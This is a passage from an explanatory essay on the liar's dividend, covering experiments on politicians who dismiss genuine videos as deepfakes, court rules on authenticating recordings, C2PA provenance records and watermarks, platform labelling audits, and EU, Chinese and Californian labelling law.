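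Trust in the media was no lower when politicians claimed misinformation than when they stayed silent. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the reporting was right. The studies tested single exposures, and many participants already distrusted the media. In another of the studies, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim reduced the gain in support from 0.08 standard deviations to almost nothing, though the gain was already small and only borderline significant.

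### A German experiment with video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that Schiff and colleagues had dismissed video too early, partly because some participants had found half of the clips familiar. At the beginning of 2024, they showed people in Germany genuine footage of Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, and Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. The participants were unlikely to know either politician. Both politicians slurred their words in the clips, and the researchers asked participants to imagine that someone on social media had accused the politicians of being drunk.

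Participants then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. They rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7, and then whether the video had been technically manipulated, from 1 (not manipulated) through 4 (undecided) to 7 (manipulated). Grohmann and colleagues had 182 participants left after excluding careless answers.

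| Average rating (1–7) | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|
| Phelan: leadership ability | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Comey: leadership ability | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Phelan: video seen as manipulated | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Comey: video seen as manipulated | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The deepfake claim raised both ratings for both politicians. But it convinced few people outright, since the average judgement of Comey's video after the claim was close to "undecided". The average judgement of Phelan's video was also close to "undecided" after he had supposedly apologised for what it showed.

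Grohmann and colleagues then estimated how much of the difference in leadership ratings came from people believing the video was fake. The deepfake claim raised the manipulation rating by 0.94 points, and each extra point on that scale was associated with a leadership rating 0.22 points higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.20 points, only about 16% of the total difference of 1.22 points in leadership ratings. A single question is a rough measure of belief, so the true share could be larger, but most of the difference needs another explanation.

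The apology is the most likely explanation. Politicians who apologise for being drunk at work confirm a failing that bears directly on leadership, which those who blame a deepfake avoid doing. Since no group saw the video without a response, the experiment cannot show whether the false claim helped the politicians or the apology hurt them. The apology may also explain why the difference was so large, at roughly one standard deviation, when Schiff and colleagues had found an advantage of only 0.10 over an apology. In their study, the politicians apologised for offensive remarks, and participants reported their support for the politicians instead of judging their competence.

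The sample also limits the result. About 63% of participants were students, and the average age was 30. None could vote for either politician, and because the politicians were unfamiliar, participants lacked the party loyalties and prior opinions that voters bring to a real scandal. The data are nearly three years old, and people have since seen far more generated video.

As in the American studies, the politician's response did not measurably change trust in the media. Participants who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less, but the correlation was weak, and distrust could as easily have caused the suspicion as resulted from it.

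Together, the two papers show that a false claim of fakery can leave a politician better off than apologizing would. They do not establish that it helps more than staying silent when people have seen a video, which is the comparison that matters most for recorded evidence.

### Proving that a recording is genuine

Viewers often cannot tell whether a video is real by looking more closely. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, cites work by Köbis and colleagues in which people distinguished real videos from deepfakes no better than chance and overestimated their ability to do so. That work dates from 2021, and generated video has become much more realistic since. Detection software may also fail, because forgers can train their systems to evade it. People therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as who made the recording, whether other recordings exist and what witnesses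 remember.

US federal rules already require a party that offers a recording to provide enough support for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. An example of the liar's dividend came up in an American court in 2023, in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla had crashed while on Autopilot. His family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on what Autopilot could do. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details and that, as a famous person, he was the subject of many deepfakes. They could suggest that the recordings might be fake without having to show that they were. Judge Evette Pennypacker called the argument "deeply troubling" because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they had said in public. She tentatively ordered Musk to testify about whether he had made the statements.

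In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed rule on AI evidence, Rule 707, for public comment. It would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, such as a software analysis of an accident. The rule concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine, so it would not help courts decide whether a disputed recording is real.

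The committee responsible for the rules had also drafted a provision on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), but kept it in reserve instead of publishing it. Under the draft, a party that called a recording a deepfake would first have to present evidence that someone had fabricated it with AI. If it did, the other side would have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. A bare denial like the one in the Tesla case would not be enough, although a person who really had been deepfaked might struggle to find evidence of the fabrication.

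## Can labels and provenance records answer the problem?

A label tells viewers that AI generated or altered content, which protects them from fakes. A provenance record can also help someone prove that footage came from a camera, which protects genuine footage from the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains from being able to dismiss a real recording as fake. Lawmakers have so far concentrated on marking generated content, which does little for people whose genuine recordings are dismissed.

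### Labels, watermarks and signed records

A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as an "AI" icon in the corner of a picture. It is easy to understand but also to crop out. A watermark is a signal that the generating software hides in the pixels or sound for matching software to detect. Because it is part of the content, it should survive changes such as compression or higher contrast.

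A provenance record is metadata, information attached to the file rather than part of the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Sony, Nikon, the Associated Press, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, these records, known as Content Credentials, can record the camera that took a picture, the software that edited it or the AI system that generated it.

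Software signs a record by computing a hash, a short code that changes if the file's contents change, and encrypting it with a secret key. A certificate links that key to an organisation, such as a camera maker or a newspaper. Anyone can later recompute the hash and compare it with the signed one. Someone can still delete the record, but they cannot alter the picture without invalidating the signature.

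A screenshot loses a file's metadata but may keep its watermark. A watermark, however, holds little information and requires the right detector. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) therefore asks companies to use both metadata and watermarks for most images, audio and video. It also says that forensic detection, which looks for traces of generation in unmarked files, is not yet mature enough to meet the legal standard.

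In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, looked for watermark detectors from thirteen companies. It found six and fooled all but one of them. Even a perfect detector would recognise only the marks it was built to find. Forgers can choose software that adds none, so a result of "no watermark found" does not mean that a picture came from a camera.

### One photograph, with and without its record

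Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture of a minister shaking hands with a businessman the minister denies ever meeting. When her camera saves the file, it signs it and records the device and the time. A picture editor crops and brightens the photograph in software that adds both changes to the record. The newspaper then signs the finished version and publishes it.

If the record reaches readers intact, they can check which camera produced the file, what the editor did to it and whether anything has changed since the newspaper signed it. The minister can no longer simply say that AI made the picture and would have to claim that someone stole a signing key, hired a lookalike or photographed a screen. The record cannot rule these out or show that the caption is accurate. Readers still have to trust the people who signed it, much as Habgood-Coote says viewers have always relied on those who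 film and edit the news.

Provenance records often fail checks for innocent reasons. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, from a standards body for the news industry, sorts check results into several groups. "Modified" means that the signature is sound but the image has changed since it was signed, typically because a web server compressed it again. The reader cannot tell from this result whether a server shrank the file or a forger repainted a face. A check can also fail because a certificate has expired or the software does not recognise a legitimate signer.

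If a social platform strips the provenance record from a newspaper's photograph, the picture looks the same to readers as one from a camera that never made a record, or a fake whose maker removed the marks. The newspaper can still publish its signed original as proof, but people scrolling past the copy won't see it.

At present, a missing provenance record gives almost no indication of whether a photograph is genuine. In mid-2026 IPTC found records on only 15 of the 6,845 images it sampled from websites, or 0.22%. OpenAI had signed six of those records, IPTC itself four, Adobe three and Canva two. None carried a camera maker's certificate.

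Wider use of provenance records would make a missing record stronger evidence that a photograph is fake. Suppose a reader begins with even odds that a photograph is genuine, and fakes never carry a valid camera record. If one genuine photograph in ten has a record, finding none lowers the odds only to 9 to 10. If nine in ten have one, finding none lowers the odds to 1 to 10. The drawback is that the minister would then have a better excuse than he has today for dismissing a bystander's unsigned picture.

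Some newsrooms already use provenance records. IPTC reports that Ukraine's public broadcaster digitally signs its journalism and that a Japanese broadcaster has used the C2PA provenance standard in production for a year.

### What happens on social platforms

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* tested whether platforms act on the marks in uploaded content. In March 2026 its reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, then posted them on five platforms that had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%. YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. All except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, which used 516 posts.

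Part of the problem is that companies write and read different metadata. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Meta's generator marked images with an older IPTC field. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Google and OpenAI use C2PA records instead. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but according to Indicator, it did not appear to add C2PA records to its own generator's output.

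These were easy cases, since the reporter used well-known tools and was not trying to hide anything. A forger would use lesser-known tools and try to hide the forgery, so the rates for deceptive content are probably lower. The audit also covered only generated content, so it does not show how often platforms keep the camera record of a genuine photograph.

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

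### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act sets separate duties for "providers", who develop AI systems, and "deployers", who use them. Providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Deployers must tell people when content they publish is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

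Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, and that deadline has now passed. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. According to COBALT, another law firm, nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a large stock of unmarked synthetic media will remain online.

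The code of practice sets out technical steps for meeting these duties. Signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, while under European Commission guidance other companies must show that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November 2026 the European Commission (2026) had listed 266 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The code does not name C2PA, but according to IPTC (2026) no other technology meets the code's requirement for signed metadata. By 2 February 2027 signatories must also make their detectors work together, so that fact-checkers no longer have to try each company's tool separately.

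China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. A 2025 amendment moved the act's start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms and camera makers.

| | Developers | Platforms | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mark all generated content for machines; make it detectable | The code only encourages them to keep metadata | Disclose deepfakes and some public-interest text |
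| China | Add metadata, plus a visible or audible label where content could mislead | Check metadata and label content as generated, possibly generated or suspected | Declare generated content when posting it |
| California | If they have over a million monthly users, embed hidden marks, offer a visible label and provide a free detector | From 2027, large platforms must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | No general duty to label |

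EU rules therefore leave a gap where Indicator found most of the failures, because a platform can still discard a mark that a developer applied correctly. California's amendment is also the only one of these measures aimed directly at genuine recordings. It requires camera and phone makers to offer owners a way to embed provenance data in their recordings, on devices first produced for sale from 2028.

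The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes excludes personal, non-professional use. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, quoted by the blog Ravinote (2026), posting a deepfake publicly should not count as purely personal. The duty applies to whoever uses the AI system. For "Trump Gaza", that means the two filmmakers, and it is unclear whether the Act's wording would cover a politician who only reposted their video. The filmmakers could rely on a lighter rule for evident satire, which lets people disclose AI content in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

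The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than usual, covering images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Outdoor Group's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that the final guidelines extend the definition to "plausibly existing subjects". That would include a portrait of an invented customer who resembles nobody in particular. In Baudrillard's terms, the rule then covers images that mask an absence as well as those that distort a reality. The test is still whether the image misleads someone, so the law depends on a difference between true and false that he thought simulation had undone.

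### Does a label on the fake make everything else look real?

Baudrillard argued that Disneyland, by being openly imaginary, persuades people that the America outside it is real. He never wrote about AI labels, but his argument can be extended to them. If some pictures carry an "AI" icon, viewers may assume that the rest show the world as it is. Smith's related objection to unmasking fakes concerns the belief that a truth lies behind the image, not the effect on how viewers see other images.

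Researchers can test a modest version of the objection. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put fact-checking warnings on some false news headlines and left others unmarked. Participants rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. In a second experiment, the researchers asked people which headlines they would share. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, probably because people no longer took a missing warning as approval.

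An AI label doesn't mean that the content is false, since generated pictures can illustrate true stories. Under the EU code, labels are not meant to give "information about the trustworthiness of the content". Viewers may still take them as warnings of falsehood. If AI labels work like fact-checking warnings, a platform that labels only one in seven generated images, as Instagram did in the audit, could make the six it misses more believable. The experiment also suggests that marking genuine recordings as well as generated ones could remedy this.

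Baudrillard's own version goes further, since he thought the unlabelled world was also a product of models. Photography gives this some support. The AI Act exempts tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the original, so smartphone pictures can go unlabelled even when software has invented some of their detail. But the exemption distinguishes between degrees of alteration, and that distinction can be useful even if it is imprecise, because a sharpened photograph of the handshake still shows that the two men met.

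Labels on genuine pictures seem to increase trust. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed each participant previews of six news articles with images. Some previews had a provenance label, at one of three levels of detail, and others had none. Participants who saw the labels found the images more transparent and credible, and trusted the news source more.

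This fits Oleg Maltsev's claim that generated images raise the value of documented origin. He argues that looking convincing used to require a history, such as a witness, an institution or years of practice, and that AI has made the appearance easy to produce without that history, so proof of origin becomes scarce. He expects people to question unmarked pictures more, while the Disneyland objection predicts that they will question them less.

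Neither side has decisive evidence. Trattner and colleagues showed people the labels, which does not show that anyone would look for them, and Maltsev himself says that people are losing the habit of asking where things come from. A signed C2PA record can supply the time, the device and the edits, but Maltsev also wants the surrounding frames and context, which depend on photographers and newsrooms keeping their material.

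The two predictions may hold for different people. An editor deciding whether to publish a photograph has time to ask where it came from and a reputation to lose. Someone scrolling through a feed has neither, and is more likely to assume that an unlabeled image is real.

### Authentication trails and life logs

Chesney and Citron considered technical remedies before any of these laws existed. In *Deep Fakes*, they survey responses ranging from civil and criminal liability to "immutable authentication trails" and conclude that there are "no silver-bullet solutions". They also foresaw a market for what they call alibi services, such as life logging, in which people continuously record their own movements and conversations.

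A recording's authentication trail helps to show that it is genuine, so it works against the minister who lies about the handshake. A person's life log helps an innocent minister, who could use it to show that he was somewhere else at the time a deepfake shows him taking a bribe. No label or watermark gives him that proof if the forger used software that leaves no marks.

Life logging involves surveillance, and Chesney and Citron call it "privacy-destructive". They present their warning about the incentives for such remedies as one of their article's new contributions. The worry is reasonable, because a log also records everyone its owner meets, whether or not they agreed. If many public figures kept logs, refusing to keep one could start to look like an admission of guilt.

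Signed photographs raise a smaller version of this problem. A record of the photographer, place and time helps strangers trust a recording, but the same details could expose someone who films police violence in a dictatorship. The EU code encourages companies to add more detailed provenance information, but partly addresses this risk by telling them to leave out privacy-sensitive data unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

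### The two ideas in policy documents

At a hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, the chairman of the US House Intelligence Committee used the term "liar's dividend" in his opening statement, and Citron testified.

The recitals of the EU code, the introductory paragraphs that give its reasons, list deception, manipulation, fraud, impersonation and damage to "trust in the information ecosystem", but do not mention people who dismiss genuine recordings. The omission matches the code's content, which deals almost entirely with marking what AI has made.

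The words "hyperreality" and "simulacra" don't appear in those recitals either. The closest passage is about how people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from human work. That resembles the popular use of "hyperreality" for convincing fakes, but it isn't evidence of Baudrillard's influence, since anyone could make the same observation after watching recent AI video.
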